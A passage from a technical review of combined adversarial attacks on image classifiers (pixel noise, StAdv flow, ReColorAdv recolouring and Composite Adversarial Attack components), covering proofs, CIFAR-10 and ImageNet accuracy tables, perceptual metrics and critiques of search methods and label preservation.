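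$$\mathcal{L}_{flow}=\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in N(p)}\sqrt{(\Delta u^{(p)}-\Delta u^{(q)})^2+(\Delta v^{(p)}-\Delta v^{(q)})^2}.$$

This term penalizes ripples and tears but not the distance pixels move, so shifting the whole image by ten pixels would not be penalized. Jordan and colleagues therefore added a hard limit of 1.6 pixels in each direction for CIFAR-10.

Xiao and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 networks trained on PGD noise. Their deformation attack, StAdv, succeeded on 49.2% and 31.6% of images, while the better of two noise attacks succeeded on 22.8% and 14.9%. The researchers also showed people an original image and its altered version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the altered image in 47.0% of trials, plus or minus 2.0 points, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. With 2,740 answers, that margin is about the size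 of a 95% interval, so people seem to have noticed the deformation slightly more often than chance would explain.

### One colour function for every pixel

ReColorAdv replaces each colour $c$ in the image with $f(c)$, so two pixels of the same colour still match after recolouring, wherever they are. The attacker sets $f$ freely on a grid of colours, and the attack interpolates between the grid points.

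Laidlaw and Feizi mainly use a grid in CIELUV, a colour space that separates lightness from hue and in which equal distances look roughly equal to people. A noise-trained model kept 74.9% accuracy against the attack in ordinary red-green-blue coordinates, but only 50.6% in CIELUV.

Each colour coordinate can move by at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. (The paper gives this as 6 units of lightness and 3 units on each of the other two axes, but its own scaling formula gives 12 units on those axes.) A smoothness penalty like StAdv's also discourages the attacker from moving similar colours in different directions. This penalty provides much of the constraint on small images. The grid has 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 points, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so without the penalty the attacker could move many of the image's shades almost independently.

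Removing colour from the images does not stop the attack, because the attack can still change lightness. A classifier that converted every image to greyscale but had no adversarial training kept only 4.1% accuracy.

### Images that only a combination can reach

A strip of four grey pixels, three dark and one light, shows what each type of perturbation can do alone. Suppose noise can change a pixel by up to 0.1, flow can sample from up to half a pixel away within the strip, and recolouring can change any shade by up to 0.15.

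| Change | Resulting strip |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.80 |
| Noise on the first pixel | 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.80 |
| Flow at the third pixel | 0.20, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 |
| Recolouring | 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.95 |

Pixel noise can give two identical pixels in a flat area different values. Recolouring cannot do this, and deformation has no effect where all neighbouring pixels are equal. At an edge, however, deformation can change a pixel by much more than the noise limit. Recolouring can shift a whole flat region beyond that limit. It can also create shades lighter than any in the original image, which deformation cannot do because it only averages existing pixels.

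Jordan and colleagues base a proof on the difference between flat areas and edges. Let $\delta$ be the noise limit and $\epsilon$ the flow limit, with $\epsilon$ at most one pixel. Suppose the image has a pixel $p$ in a flat area, which differs from each of its neighbours by less than $\delta/2\epsilon$, and a pixel $q$ at an edge, which differs from a horizontal or vertical neighbour by more than $\delta/\epsilon$.

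If flow moves $p$ by $\epsilon_h$ horizontally and $\epsilon_v$ vertically, the neighbours' combined weight in the average is $\epsilon_h+\epsilon_v-\epsilon_h\epsilon_v$, which is at most $2\epsilon$. Flow therefore changes $p$ by less than $2\epsilon\cdot\delta/2\epsilon=\delta$, whereas noise can change it by exactly $\delta$. At $q$, a flow of $\epsilon$ towards the contrasting neighbour changes the pixel by more than $\epsilon\cdot\delta/\epsilon=\delta$, which is more than noise can change it. Therefore, neither attack alone can produce an image with the full noise at $p$ and the full flow at $q$.

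On the strip, the combination gives 0.30, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80. Noise alone cannot raise the third pixel by 0.30, and flow alone cannot change the first pixel. Real images easily meet the two conditions. For noise of 8 brightness levels out of 255 and flow of 0.8 pixels, the thresholds are 5 and 10 levels. Jordan and colleagues checked 384 random CIFAR-10 images and found both kinds of pixel in every one.

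Laidlaw and Feizi prove their result for noise and contrast by constructing an image that only the combination can produce. The noise has radius $\epsilon_1$, and the contrast factor lies between $1-\epsilon_2$ and $1+\epsilon_2$, with $\epsilon_2>\epsilon_1$. Take an image whose second pixel is brighter than $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_2$, multiply every pixel by the smallest allowed factor, $k=1-\epsilon_2$, and add $\epsilon_1$ to the first pixel only:

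$$\tilde{x}=(kx_1+\epsilon_1,\;kx_2,\;\dots,\;kx_n).$$

Noise alone cannot produce this image, because the second pixel has moved by $\epsilon_2x_2$, which is more than $\epsilon_1$. A contrast factor alone cannot produce it either, because the factor would have to be $k$ to match the second pixel, and the first pixel would then be too dark by $\epsilon_1$.

Neither proof shows that a classifier gets any of these extra images wrong. That takes an experiment.

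### Accuracy under each attack and each combination

Both teams optimize the noise, the flow and the colour function together. Each step updates all the parameters using their gradients, then brings each set back within its own limits. Jordan and colleagues found that the order of the perturbations made little difference.

Laidlaw and Feizi tested pixel noise, deformation and recolouring alone and in every combination, making seven attacks. The table gives the models' CIFAR-10 accuracy under each attack, in per cent, with noise of up to 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes a model when noise changes its prediction.

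| Attack | Undefended | Trained on noise | Trained on flow + noise | Trained on all three | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 84.8 | 82.1 | 88.9 | 84.4 |
| Recolouring | 3.0 | 50.6 | 42.7 | 17.2 | 59.2 |
| Noise | 0.0 | 30.6 | 35.4 | 7.3 | 53.6 |
| Flow | 0.9 | 16.0 | 21.9 | 3.5 | 26.6 |
| Recolouring + flow | 0.8 | 11.7 | 13.4 | 3.3 | 17.5 |
| Recolouring + noise | 0.0 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 5.5 | 22.0 |
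| Flow + noise | 0.0 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 3.7 | 8.6 |
| All three | 0.0 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |

Combining attacks adds almost nothing on the undefended model, because noise alone already reduces its accuracy to zero. The TRADES model kept more than half its accuracy under noise, the type of attack it had trained on, but ReColorAdv, StAdv and noise together reduced its accuracy to 5.7%. That combination succeeded on 93% of the images that the model had initially classified correctly. StAdv and noise caused most of the drop, reducing accuracy to 8.6% without any recolouring.

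The 5.7% probably still overstates accuracy under the combined attack. With 100 search steps instead of 300, the same attack left 8.1%, whereas accuracy under noise alone barely changed (53.8% and 53.6%). The combined attack has more parameters to optimize and may still have been improving after 300 steps. The search clearly fell short on a model trained on recolouring and noise, which kept 2.7% accuracy under flow alone but 4.6% under all three perturbations, even though the combined attack could have used the same flow and left the rest unchanged.

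A model can have low accuracy under a combination of attacks even if mixing the types in one image adds nothing. If two attacks fool the model on entirely different images, an attacker who uses whichever works on each image already lowers accuracy by the sum of the two separate drops. Only a drop larger than that sum proves that the mixture fools the model on images that withstood both attacks alone.

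Recolouring and noise pass this test against the TRADES model. Recolouring alone lowers accuracy by 25.2 points and noise alone by 30.8, a total of 56.0, but the two combined lower it by 62.4. The model therefore misclassified at least 6.4% of the test images only when the two attacks were combined. The test is inconclusive for most other entries, because the separate losses add up to more than the model's initial accuracy.

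Engstrom and colleagues found that combining noise with rotations and translations reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of the separate reductions. This does not settle whether mixing helps, because choosing whichever attack works on each image would reduce accuracy by the same amount if the two attacks succeeded on different images. They report the result only as curves, for PGD at several noise limits combined with either random rotations and translations or a full grid of them.

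Jordan and colleagues tested a similar pair, combining noise with rotations of up to 7.5 degrees and shifts of up to 3.2 pixels. On their noise-trained model, the spatial attack alone lowered accuracy by 22.4 points, noise alone by 43.1 and the two together by 62.6, slightly less than the sum. They searched for the rotations with PGD, which often misses the worst angle, so the spatial attack was probably weaker than it could have been.

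### Training on combined attacks

Jordan and colleagues also trained separate CIFAR-10 models on single and combined attacks. The table gives the accuracy of each model in per cent.

| Training | No attack | Noise | Flow | Flow + noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Noise | 81.3 | 38.1 | 14.0 | 5.4 |
| Flow | 83.6 | 0.4 | 23.9 | 0.1 |
| Flow + noise | 82.1 | 36.7 | 24.3 | 9.7 |

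Training on flow gave almost no protection against noise, and training on noise gave only a little against flow. Engstrom and colleagues saw a similar lack of transfer from noise training to rotations and translations. Under the full grid of these transformations, their noise-trained CIFAR-10 model kept 6.0% accuracy, compared with 2.8% for an ordinary model. On MNIST, noise training reduced accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%.

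Jordan and colleagues' results do not quite support their conclusion that the best defence against any attack is training on that attack alone. The model trained on the combination did marginally better against flow than the flow-trained model, and it lost only 1.4 points against noise. In Laidlaw and Feizi's experiments, training on flow and noise raised accuracy under noise from 30.6% to 35.4%. Adding flow to the training therefore seems to do little harm, but the gain is also small, since both models still failed on more than 90% of images under the attack they had trained on.

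Adding recolouring to the training worked badly. The model trained on all three types kept 7.3% accuracy under noise, compared with 30.6% for the noise-trained model, and did worse against the triple attack than the model trained without recolouring. A weak attack during training may explain this. Laidlaw and Feizi trained with 100 search steps and tested with 300. Under noise alone, the extra steps reduced the accuracy of the model trained on all three types from 18.0% to 7.3%, but the noise-trained model only fell from 32.2% to 30.6%. The model trained on all three may have learned to make a short search fail rather than to resist the perturbations. Later work on generalized adversarial training studied the same problem with more perturbation types.

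### Strength at equal visual distortion

To compare attacks of different kinds at the same size, researchers need a common measure of how different two images look. Jordan and colleagues used two. The first is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, write it as

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x_1,x_2)=\frac{(2\mu_1\mu_2+c_1)(2\sigma_{12}+c_2)}{(\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2+c_1)(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+c_2)}.$$

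Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{12}$ the covariance between the images, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Programs usually compute SSIM in small windows and average the results.

The strip of four pixels shows how SSIM differs from a pixel norm. The recoloured strip and the strip with flow are both at an L2 distance of exactly 0.3 from the original, but their SSIM scores differ because recolouring keeps the pattern intact (0.94) and flow blurs the edge (0.85).

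The second measure, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). It passes both images through a network trained to classify photographs and compares the internal activations. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use a simple version. At each position in each layer, they scale the activations to length one. They then divide by the square root of the layer's area, so that large layers do not dominate, and join everything into one vector $\phi(x)$. The distance is

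$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2,$$

and 0 means that the activations match. The original version also weights the activations to fit human judgements.

Jordan and colleagues took their model trained on flow and noise, attacked it under various limits, and measured the average distortion. They multiplied LPIPS by 1,000 and 1 − SSIM by 100. Lower values of both mean the changes are less visible.

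| Noise limit (of 255) | Flow limit (pixels) | LPIPS | 1 − SSIM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2.83 | 1.79 | 36.09% |
| 0 | 1.6 | 5.00 | 3.63 | 24.30% |
| 8 | 0.4 | 2.63 | 1.56 | 22.81% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 28.20% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.45 | 2.57 | 22.03% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.13 | 2.75 | 9.74% |

The most informative row combines full noise with a quarter of the flow. This mixture left lower accuracy than either attack alone, and its images were closer to the originals on both measures. Compared with noise alone, it lowered accuracy by another 13 points and LPIPS by 7%. The mixture with both limits halved was weaker than full flow, but its LPIPS distance was little more than half as large. It was also stronger than noise alone, at slightly lower distortion.

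An attacker with more options changes the image less, probably because further changes no longer improve the attack's loss once the classifier makes an error. If a little flow produces the error early, the noise does not need to grow to its limit.

The full-strength combination, however, had an LPIPS 46% higher than that of noise alone, so some of its strength comes from larger changes. The same probably applies to the 5.7% for TRADES, for which Laidlaw and Feizi report no average distortion. In a separate experiment with noise and recolouring, they varied both limits and found that the least visible attack at a given strength was always a combination.

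Jordan and colleagues ran another test to separate the effect of better searching from that of a larger allowed set of perturbations. They removed all limits and looked for the smallest LPIPS distance at which the attack fooled their noise-trained model. Noise alone and noise with flow both succeeded on every image, but noise alone needed an average distance of 0.231, while noise with flow needed 0.158, or 32% less. The attack did not optimize SSIM, but 1 − SSIM also fell, by 36%.

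With unlimited noise, an attacker can turn an image into any other image, including every deformed version of it. Adding flow therefore gave the attacker no new images in this test. It improved the attack only by making good images easier to find, so a perfect search over noise alone would have done at least as well.

Newer work does not seem to have repeated this comparison for noise, flow and recolouring. The closest recent counterpart is the attack by Nafi and colleagues, which blends the outputs of ten noise attacks and learns the blending weights by rewarding both misclassification and high SSIM. Against a robust CIFAR-100 model, it succeeded on 99.8% of images on average, with an SSIM of 0.94. A rival attack built on a diffusion model, a type of image generator, succeeded on 77.2% with an SSIM of 0.91. Mixing again improved both strength and similarity, but the mixture included no deformation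 or recolouring.

### How well the metrics match human judgement

These comparisons are reliable only if the two measures are. Laidlaw and colleagues asked people on a crowdsourcing site how visible they found seven types of adversarial change, including noise, flow and recolouring, at several strengths. LPIPS correlated well with the answers across all seven types.

A larger study, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), was much less favourable. It had 346 people rate real photographs and images from six attacks without pixel limits, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models. People could tell the altered images from real ones for all six attacks. *SCOOTER* also tested whether 15 metrics, including LPIPS and SSIM, ranked the altered images as people did, and none did so reliably. The highest correlation for any attack was 0.46, from TOPIQ, and SSIM reached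 only 0.07 on the same attack.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared attack types and strengths, from faint to obvious, while Fazlija and colleagues compared individual images from the same attack, which is harder. Some of those images also had only about two ratings each, and such noisy averages weaken any correlation. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because one attack had about ten ratings per image and its best correlation was still only 0.10. Jordan and colleagues' table compares averages across attacks with small limits, which is closer to Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison. Still, the gap between 2.63 and 2.83 is too small to assume that people would see the same difference.

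Recolouring is the hardest type to place on a common scale, because SSIM can overstate how noticeable a change is, while LPIPS can understate it. *Anti-I2V* (2026) describes a method that protects photographs from video generators by changing them in a perceptual colour space. The method had the lowest SSIM of the six tested but the third-best LPIPS, and the paper attributes the low SSIM to colour changes that people barely notice. In *Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates* (2025), halving the brightness visibly spoiled a sample image, yet its LPIPS was only 0.13.

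An attacker can also optimize against a metric directly, as Jordan and colleagues did with LPIPS in their unlimited test. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) cites this weakness and disagreements between metrics as reasons to report nine measures of image quality instead of one.

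## Applying colour, lighting, rotation and pixel changes one after another

Scheduled CAA finishes adjusting one perturbation type before it starts on the next, whereas Jordan and colleagues and Laidlaw and Feizi adjust all their types at once. Its six components are hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and L-infinity noise. The full method also learns the order of the components, but the order can stay fixed, and *Composite-Adv*, the code published by Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, includes a setting for this.

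With a fixed order, the attacked image is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = A_n\big(\cdots A_2(A_1(x;\delta_1);\delta_2)\cdots;\delta_n\big),\qquad \delta_k \in [\alpha_k,\beta_k],$$

where $A_k$ is component number $k$, $\delta_k$ is its strength, and $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ are the ends of its interval. Each component changes the image that the previous one produced.

### The six components

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and "clip" means that any result outside that range moves to the nearer end.

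| Component | Effect | Interval for $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | adds $\delta$ to every pixel's hue angle | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ |
| Saturation | $\mathrm{clip}(\delta \cdot s)$, where $s$ is the pixel's saturation | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | $\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)$ | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | $\mathrm{clip}(\delta \cdot x)$ | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | turns the image by $\delta$ about its centre | −10° to 10° |
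| L-infinity noise | $x+\delta$, with a separate $\delta$ for every pixel value | up to 8/255 either way on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |

Hue and saturation are two of the three numbers that describe a colour in HSV. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, which runs from red through yellow, green and blue and back to red. Saturation is the strength of the colour, from 0 for grey to 1. The third number, value, is the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue levels, and changing the hue or saturation does not affect it. A grey pixel looks the same after either change because its saturation stays at 0.

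The paper's formula for hue clips the angle at 0 and $2\pi$. Taken literally, the formula would change cyan, blue and magenta all to red after a half-turn. Kornia, the image library the code depends on, wraps the angle around the colour wheel, so the same half-turn changes them to red, yellow and green respectively.

The contrast component also changes brightness, because it multiplies every value by the same factor. A factor of 1.3 lightens the whole image as well as increasing its contrast. Kornia's *Adjustment* documentation page lists a second definition that stretches values away from the image's mean grey level. With the same factor and a mean of 0.5, that version would darken a pixel of 0.2 to 0.11, whereas plain multiplication lightens it to 0.26. Brightness and contrast therefore overlap in scheduled CAA, and together they can lighten or darken an image much more than either can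 alone.

For rotation, let $c$ be the centre coordinate of a square image. The pixel at $(i,j)$ moves to

$$i' = c+\cos\theta\,(i-c)+\sin\theta\,(j-c),\qquad j' = c-\sin\theta\,(i-c)+\cos\theta\,(j-c).$$

At 10 degrees, a corner pixel of a CIFAR-10 image moves by nearly four pixels, while pixels near the centre barely move.

### Searching one component at a time

Component-wise PGD starts each component at a random value in its interval. If $x_{k-1}$ is the image that component $k$ receives, each step is

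$$\delta_k^{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[\alpha_k,\beta_k]}\Big(\delta_k^{t}+\eta_k\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{\delta_k} L(\theta, A_k(x_{k-1};\delta_k^{t}), y)\big)\Big).$$

The clipping keeps $\delta_k$ inside its interval.

Because the formula uses only the sign of the gradient, a component with a single parameter moves by the same amount at every step. Hsiung and colleagues set this step size to $\eta_k = 2.5\,(\beta_k-\alpha_k)/2T$ and use $T=10$ steps in testing, so each step covers one eighth of the interval. The step is 0.05 for brightness, 0.075 for saturation and contrast, 2.5 degrees for rotation and 45 degrees for hue.

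Suppose brightness starts at 0.03 and the gradient points towards a brighter image. The search moves in steps of 0.05, to 0.08, 0.13 and 0.18. The next step would reach 0.23, so clipping brings it back to 0.20, where it stays as long as the gradient does not change direction. If the most harmful value were 0.10, the search would jump back and forth between 0.08 and 0.13 without ever testing it.

Steps of 45 degrees are very coarse for hue. Clipping also stops the search from wrapping around at the ends of the interval, $-\pi$ and $\pi$, even though both produce the same colours. A search that reaches a shift of 180 degrees cannot continue to 190, although the equivalent shift of −170 degrees is in the interval.

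When a component has finished its steps, the attack passes the altered image to the next component. It checks the classifier's prediction before every step and stops at the first mistake. The remaining components are then not applied, so a successful "six-component" attack may have used only one or two. Without early stopping, the success rate falls by about 2 points. Hsiung and colleagues attribute this to the irregular shape of the loss. A later step can evidently undo an error caused by an earlier one.

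Each component maximizes the loss on the current image and does not account for the changes later components could make. The toy image from the first section shows how this can fail. Its rows are 0.8 and 0.4, and the attacker wants to shrink the difference between them. Every allowed brightness shift leaves the difference at 0.40, so the gradient is zero and the brightness stays at its random starting value. The search then adjusts contrast, usually lowering it to 0.7, which cuts the difference to 0.28.

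A better attack raises both parameters to their limits. Brightness of +0.2 lifts the rows to 1.0 and 0.6. A contrast factor of 1.3 then leaves the top row at 1.0, because it is already white, and raises the bottom row to 0.78, which reduces the difference to 0.22. A search that adjusts both parameters together can find this pair, because once the top row is white, extra brightness raises only the bottom row.

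### One pixel in two orders

Take a pixel of 0.2, brightness of +0.2 and a contrast factor of 1.3. If brightness comes first, the pixel rises to 0.4 and then to 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52. If contrast comes first, it rises to 0.26 and then to 0.46. In symbols, the two results are $\delta_C(x+\delta_B)$ and $\delta_C x+\delta_B$, and the gap between them is

$$\delta_B(\delta_C-1)=0.2\times 0.3=0.06.$$

The gap is the same for every pixel that stays between 0 and 1. It is about 15 of the 255 brightness levels, nearly twice the noise budget on CIFAR-10.

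The order also affects the size of the noise. If the attacker adds noise $r$ to an image $x$ and then applies a contrast factor of 1.3, the result is $1.3x+1.3r$, so noise of 8/255 grows to 10.4/255. The finished image can then lie outside the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 around the natural comparison image, which has the same contrast change but no noise. A contrast factor of 0.7 would instead shrink the noise to 5.6/255.

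Raising the saturation can stretch noise further, because it widens the gaps between a pixel's colour levels. For example, if a reddish pixel has levels of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.40, a saturation factor of 1.3 lowers the two smaller levels to 0.34. If noise of 0.03 first changes the pixel to 0.63, 0.37 and 0.37, the same factor lowers them to 0.292. The noise in those two levels grows from 0.03 to 0.048, or 1.6 times its original size. Applying a contrast factor of 1.3 afterwards brings the total to about 2.1 times, which would turn noise of 8/255 into 16.6/255.

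The stated noise budget therefore limits the noise only at the moment the attacker adds it. If noise comes last, the finished image stays within 8/255 of the recoloured one. If it comes earlier, the attack may succeed against a noise-trained model partly because the noise ends up larger than any used in its training.

### Joint search

Hsiung and colleagues also tried adjusting all the parameters at the same time. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, against a ResNet-50 (a widely used image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10 images with L-infinity noise. The attacks applied the components in the learned order.

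| Components | One at a time | Jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Hue, saturation, noise | 64.6 | 43.2 |
| Hue, rotation, noise | 78.4 | 54.7 |
| Brightness, contrast, noise | 78.0 | 57.9 |
| All five semantic components | 75.5 | 46.3 |
| All six | 95.8 | 72.0 |

The joint search was weaker by at least 20 points in every row. Hsiung and colleagues ran 84 such comparisons across 12 models, and the joint search was stronger in only one, by 0.3 points.

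Both methods choose from the same allowed images, so a perfect search would give the same result either way. The gap shows how far the joint search fell short. This is clearer on an ordinary ResNet-50, where noise alone fooled the network on every image it had initially classified correctly, but the joint search over all six components succeeded on only 91.5% of them. The joint search could have matched the noise attack by leaving the other five components at "no change".

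Hsiung and colleagues suggest that the joint search does worse because it handles more variables at once. That could explain the result for the five semantic components, where the search adjusts five numbers instead of one. The explanation is less convincing when noise is included, since noise alone has 3,072 variables on CIFAR-10 and the other components add only five.

The number of steps may matter more. The one-at-a-time search gives each of the six components ten steps and repeats the chain up to five times as it revises the order, for up to 300 steps in total. Hsiung and colleagues do not report how many steps the joint search took. Laidlaw and Feizi's joint attack on the TRADES model was still improving after 100 steps, so such searches can need more than that. Interference between components could also contribute. Noise that suits an image at one angle may no longer suit it when the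 next step rotates the image by 2.5 degrees and shifts its hue by 45 degrees.

One-at-a-time search was the better attack in Hsiung and colleagues' experiment, but this does not show that it is better in principle. Joint search has the advantage on the toy image, and a fair test would give both methods the same number of steps.

The choice of search strongly affects the reported robustness. With the joint search alone, the noise-trained ResNet-50's robust accuracy would have appeared to be about 24%, but the one-at-a-time search lowered it to 3.7%. Even 3.7% is only an upper limit, and a better search has more room to lower the accuracy of models that still score high under the attack.

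### Grid search

With $K$ values for each of $N$ components, a grid search needs $K^N$ images. Ten values for each of the five semantic components make 100,000 images per photograph. Component-wise PGD with ten steps and five random starts needs 5 × 10 × 5 = 250 steps. When Hsiung and colleagues compared the two methods with the components applied in a fixed order, component-wise PGD succeeded more often and took far less time.

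This seems to conflict with the results of Engstrom and colleagues, whose grid of rotations and shifts was a far stronger attack than 200 steps of PGD. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that the grid is the better attack for these perturbations. A finer grid of 7,500 combinations reduced accuracy only slightly further, so the original grid of 775 had already found most of the errors.

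The number of parameters probably explains much of the difference. Engstrom and colleagues had only three, so they could test 31 angles. Testing 31 values for each of five components would take about 29 million images per photograph. Hsiung and colleagues' grids had no more than about a dozen values per component, while a gradient search with five starts of ten steps can try around 50. Their rotations also stop at 10 degrees rather than 30, which leaves fewer places for a gradient search to get stuck.

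Component-wise PGD could still be missing many harmful values. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) introduced the full-turn hue shift as an attack in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*. On CIFAR-10, a single random hue shift fooled VGG16, an older classifier, on more than 14% of images. Hsiung and colleagues' hue component, with ten gradient steps, succeeded on 14.4% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but ten guided steps should do clearly better than one random shift.

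Hosseini and Poovendran reduced VGG16's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7% by trying up to 1,000 random shifts of hue and saturation. The same attack reduced a noise-trained model's accuracy from 87.3% to 8.4%, whereas Hsiung and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50 kept 70.8% accuracy against hue changes alone and 84.8% against saturation changes alone. The gap is partly because Hosseini and Poovendran allowed larger changes. Their saturation shifts could turn an image completely grey or make its colours as strong as possible, though they started with small shifts and widened the range only when those failed.

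A simple improvement would be to keep optimising the components one at a time but replace the gradient steps for single-parameter components with a fine grid search. Trying 31 values of each of the five semantic components in turn takes only 155 images. This would avoid the local maxima that Engstrom and colleagues found in the loss for rotation, but it would still choose each value without accounting for what later components could do.

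### Whether the altered image keeps its label

An attack succeeds only if the original label is still correct. Hosseini and Poovendran's definition requires that a person see the same object in the original and altered images. They argue that a hue shift meets this condition because people have a "shape bias", a tendency to name things by shape more than by other features. They illustrated this with sample images but did not ask people to label them.

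The assumption is plausible for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include ships, trucks and horses, because a truck is still a truck if its colour changes. However, Hsiung and colleagues use the same full range of hue rotation for ImageNet, where some of the 1,000 classes depend on colour, such as red fox, grey fox and green lizard. Rotating the hue by 180 degrees makes a green lizard magenta, so "green lizard" may no longer be the only correct label.

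Models trained on composite examples offer indirect evidence about whether an object is still identifiable after a hue shift. If the shift destroyed the information needed to name the object, training could not restore it. Hsiung and colleagues' hue attack succeeded against such a model on only 1.6% of the CIFAR-10 images that the model had initially classified correctly, so the object is nearly always still identifiable, at least at the hues the search tried. On ImageNet the figure was 17.7%. The colour shift may have removed the evidence for the label in some of those images, but ImageNet is also a harder task with many similar classes, so the figure doesn't show how many.

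Fazlija and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example requires that people would give the image the same label and that it looks unmodified. They tested only whether images looked unmodified. On a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), 74 people gave images from Hosseini and Poovendran's attack an average of −1.06, compared with +0.92 for real photographs. The colour shifts are therefore easy to see, but these ratings don't show whether people would name the object differently.

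*ColorFool* (2019) describes a colour attack that leaves people's colours unchanged and keeps vegetation, sky and water within natural ranges, because viewers expect particular colours there. Rotating hue through its full range without these limits can produce green skies and blue skin. A person with blue skin is still a person, so the limits help keep images realistic more than they help preserve the correct label.

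The other intervals are mild individually, but their effects can add up in ways that checking each component separately would not reveal. Brightness of +0.2 followed by a contrast factor of 1.3 turns every value above about 0.57 pure white. A contrast factor of 0.7 followed by brightness of −0.2 turns every value below about 0.29 black. Any detail in those ranges disappears, and no later component can restore it. This could remove most of a white bird on snow or a black cat in shadow.

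Recent work still relies on the same assumption. *TaFD* calls semantic attacks "meaning-preserving". *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also draws random hue shifts from the whole colour wheel, and lets saturation and contrast factors range from 0.1 to 1.9. At a contrast factor of 0.1, the brightest possible pixel is 0.1, so the image is almost black. A classifier's mistake on such an image is weak evidence of a flaw unless people can still name the object.

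## Choosing the order of the perturbations

Hsiung and colleagues measured how much the order of perturbations matters when an attack applies them one after another. They tested attacks on ImageNet that combine L-infinity noise with a single semantic perturbation. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, against a ResNet-50 trained on L-infinity noise.

| Semantic perturbation | By itself | Before the noise | After the noise |
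|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 39.9 | 72.3 | 64.6 |
| Saturation | 6.7 | 52.4 | 49.1 |
| Rotation | 19.9 | 60.6 | 52.5 |
| Brightness | 14.6 | 56.5 | 50.9 |
| Contrast | 10.8 | 58.2 | 48.8 |

Noise alone succeeded on 46.3% of images. Adding a contrast change before the noise raised the success rate by 11.9 points, but adding it afterward raised the rate by only 2.5. All five semantic perturbations worked better before the noise than after it. The same was true for a second noise-trained network, where the order changed the success rate by 2.6 to 7.4 points. For a network trained on composite examples, the difference ranged from 0.1 points for hue to 6.7 for contrast.

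### Why noise may work better last

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a model trained on noise resists noise added to natural images but not noise added to images that a semantic attack has already changed. They illustrate this with a photograph of a warplane, which the model misclassifies when noise is added after changes to hue, saturation and rotation.

Another possible reason is that noise works best when the attacker fits it to the image after applying the other perturbations. Noise has a separate value for every pixel and colour channel, so the attacker can fit it closely to a particular image. If the attacker adds the noise first, the next perturbation changes the image that the noise was fitted to.

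The result for brightness supports this second explanation. Adding 0.2 to a pixel and then 0.01 gives the same value as adding them in the reverse order. Except at pixels that reach pure black or white, both orders can therefore produce the same images, and a perfect attacker would do about equally well with either. The real attack did more than five points better with noise last, so much of that gap probably comes from the search.

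Neither explanation has been tested directly. One test would be to fit the noise, then the contrast, and then refit the noise while still applying it first. If the success rate rose to the level seen when noise is applied last, the search would explain the gap.

### Replacing the order with weights

There are $n!$ possible orders for $n$ components, so five components have 120 and six have 720. Gradient methods can't search these directly because an order can't change by a small amount. Scheduled CAA therefore replaces the order with a matrix of weights, $Z$, where $z_{ij}$ is the weight of component $j$ in step $i$ of the chain.

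The weights are never negative, and every row and column adds up to 1. A matrix with these properties is called doubly stochastic. If all its entries are 0 or 1, it describes one definite order.

To find out which weights would increase the loss, the method builds a surrogate image. At each step it applies every component separately and blends the results according to their weights:

$$x_{\text{surr}}^{i}=\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{ij}\,A_j\big(x_{\text{surr}}^{i-1};\delta_j\big),\qquad x_{\text{surr}}^{0}=x.$$

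For the pixel of 0.2 from the previous section, with a brightness shift of +0.2 and a contrast factor of 1.3, applying brightness first gives 0.52 and applying contrast first gives 0.46. If all the weights are 0.5, the first step blends the brightness result of 0.40 and the contrast result of 0.26 into 0.33. The second step applies each perturbation to 0.33 and blends the results, 0.53 and 0.429, into about 0.48.

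The surrogate blends the two real orders with brightness applied twice, which gives 0.60, and contrast applied twice, which gives 0.338. With six components and equal weights, the blend covers 6⁶ = 46,656 sequences, of which only 720, or 1.5%, use each component once. The surrogate's loss may therefore be a poor guide to the loss of any real order.

### One update by hand

The method then changes the weights in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss:

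$$Z^{t}=\mathcal{S}\Big(\exp\Big(Z^{t-1}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z^{t-1}}\Big)\Big).$$

The exponential makes every entry positive. $\mathcal{S}$ is Sinkhorn normalisation, which divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats. Hsiung and colleagues use 20 repetitions.

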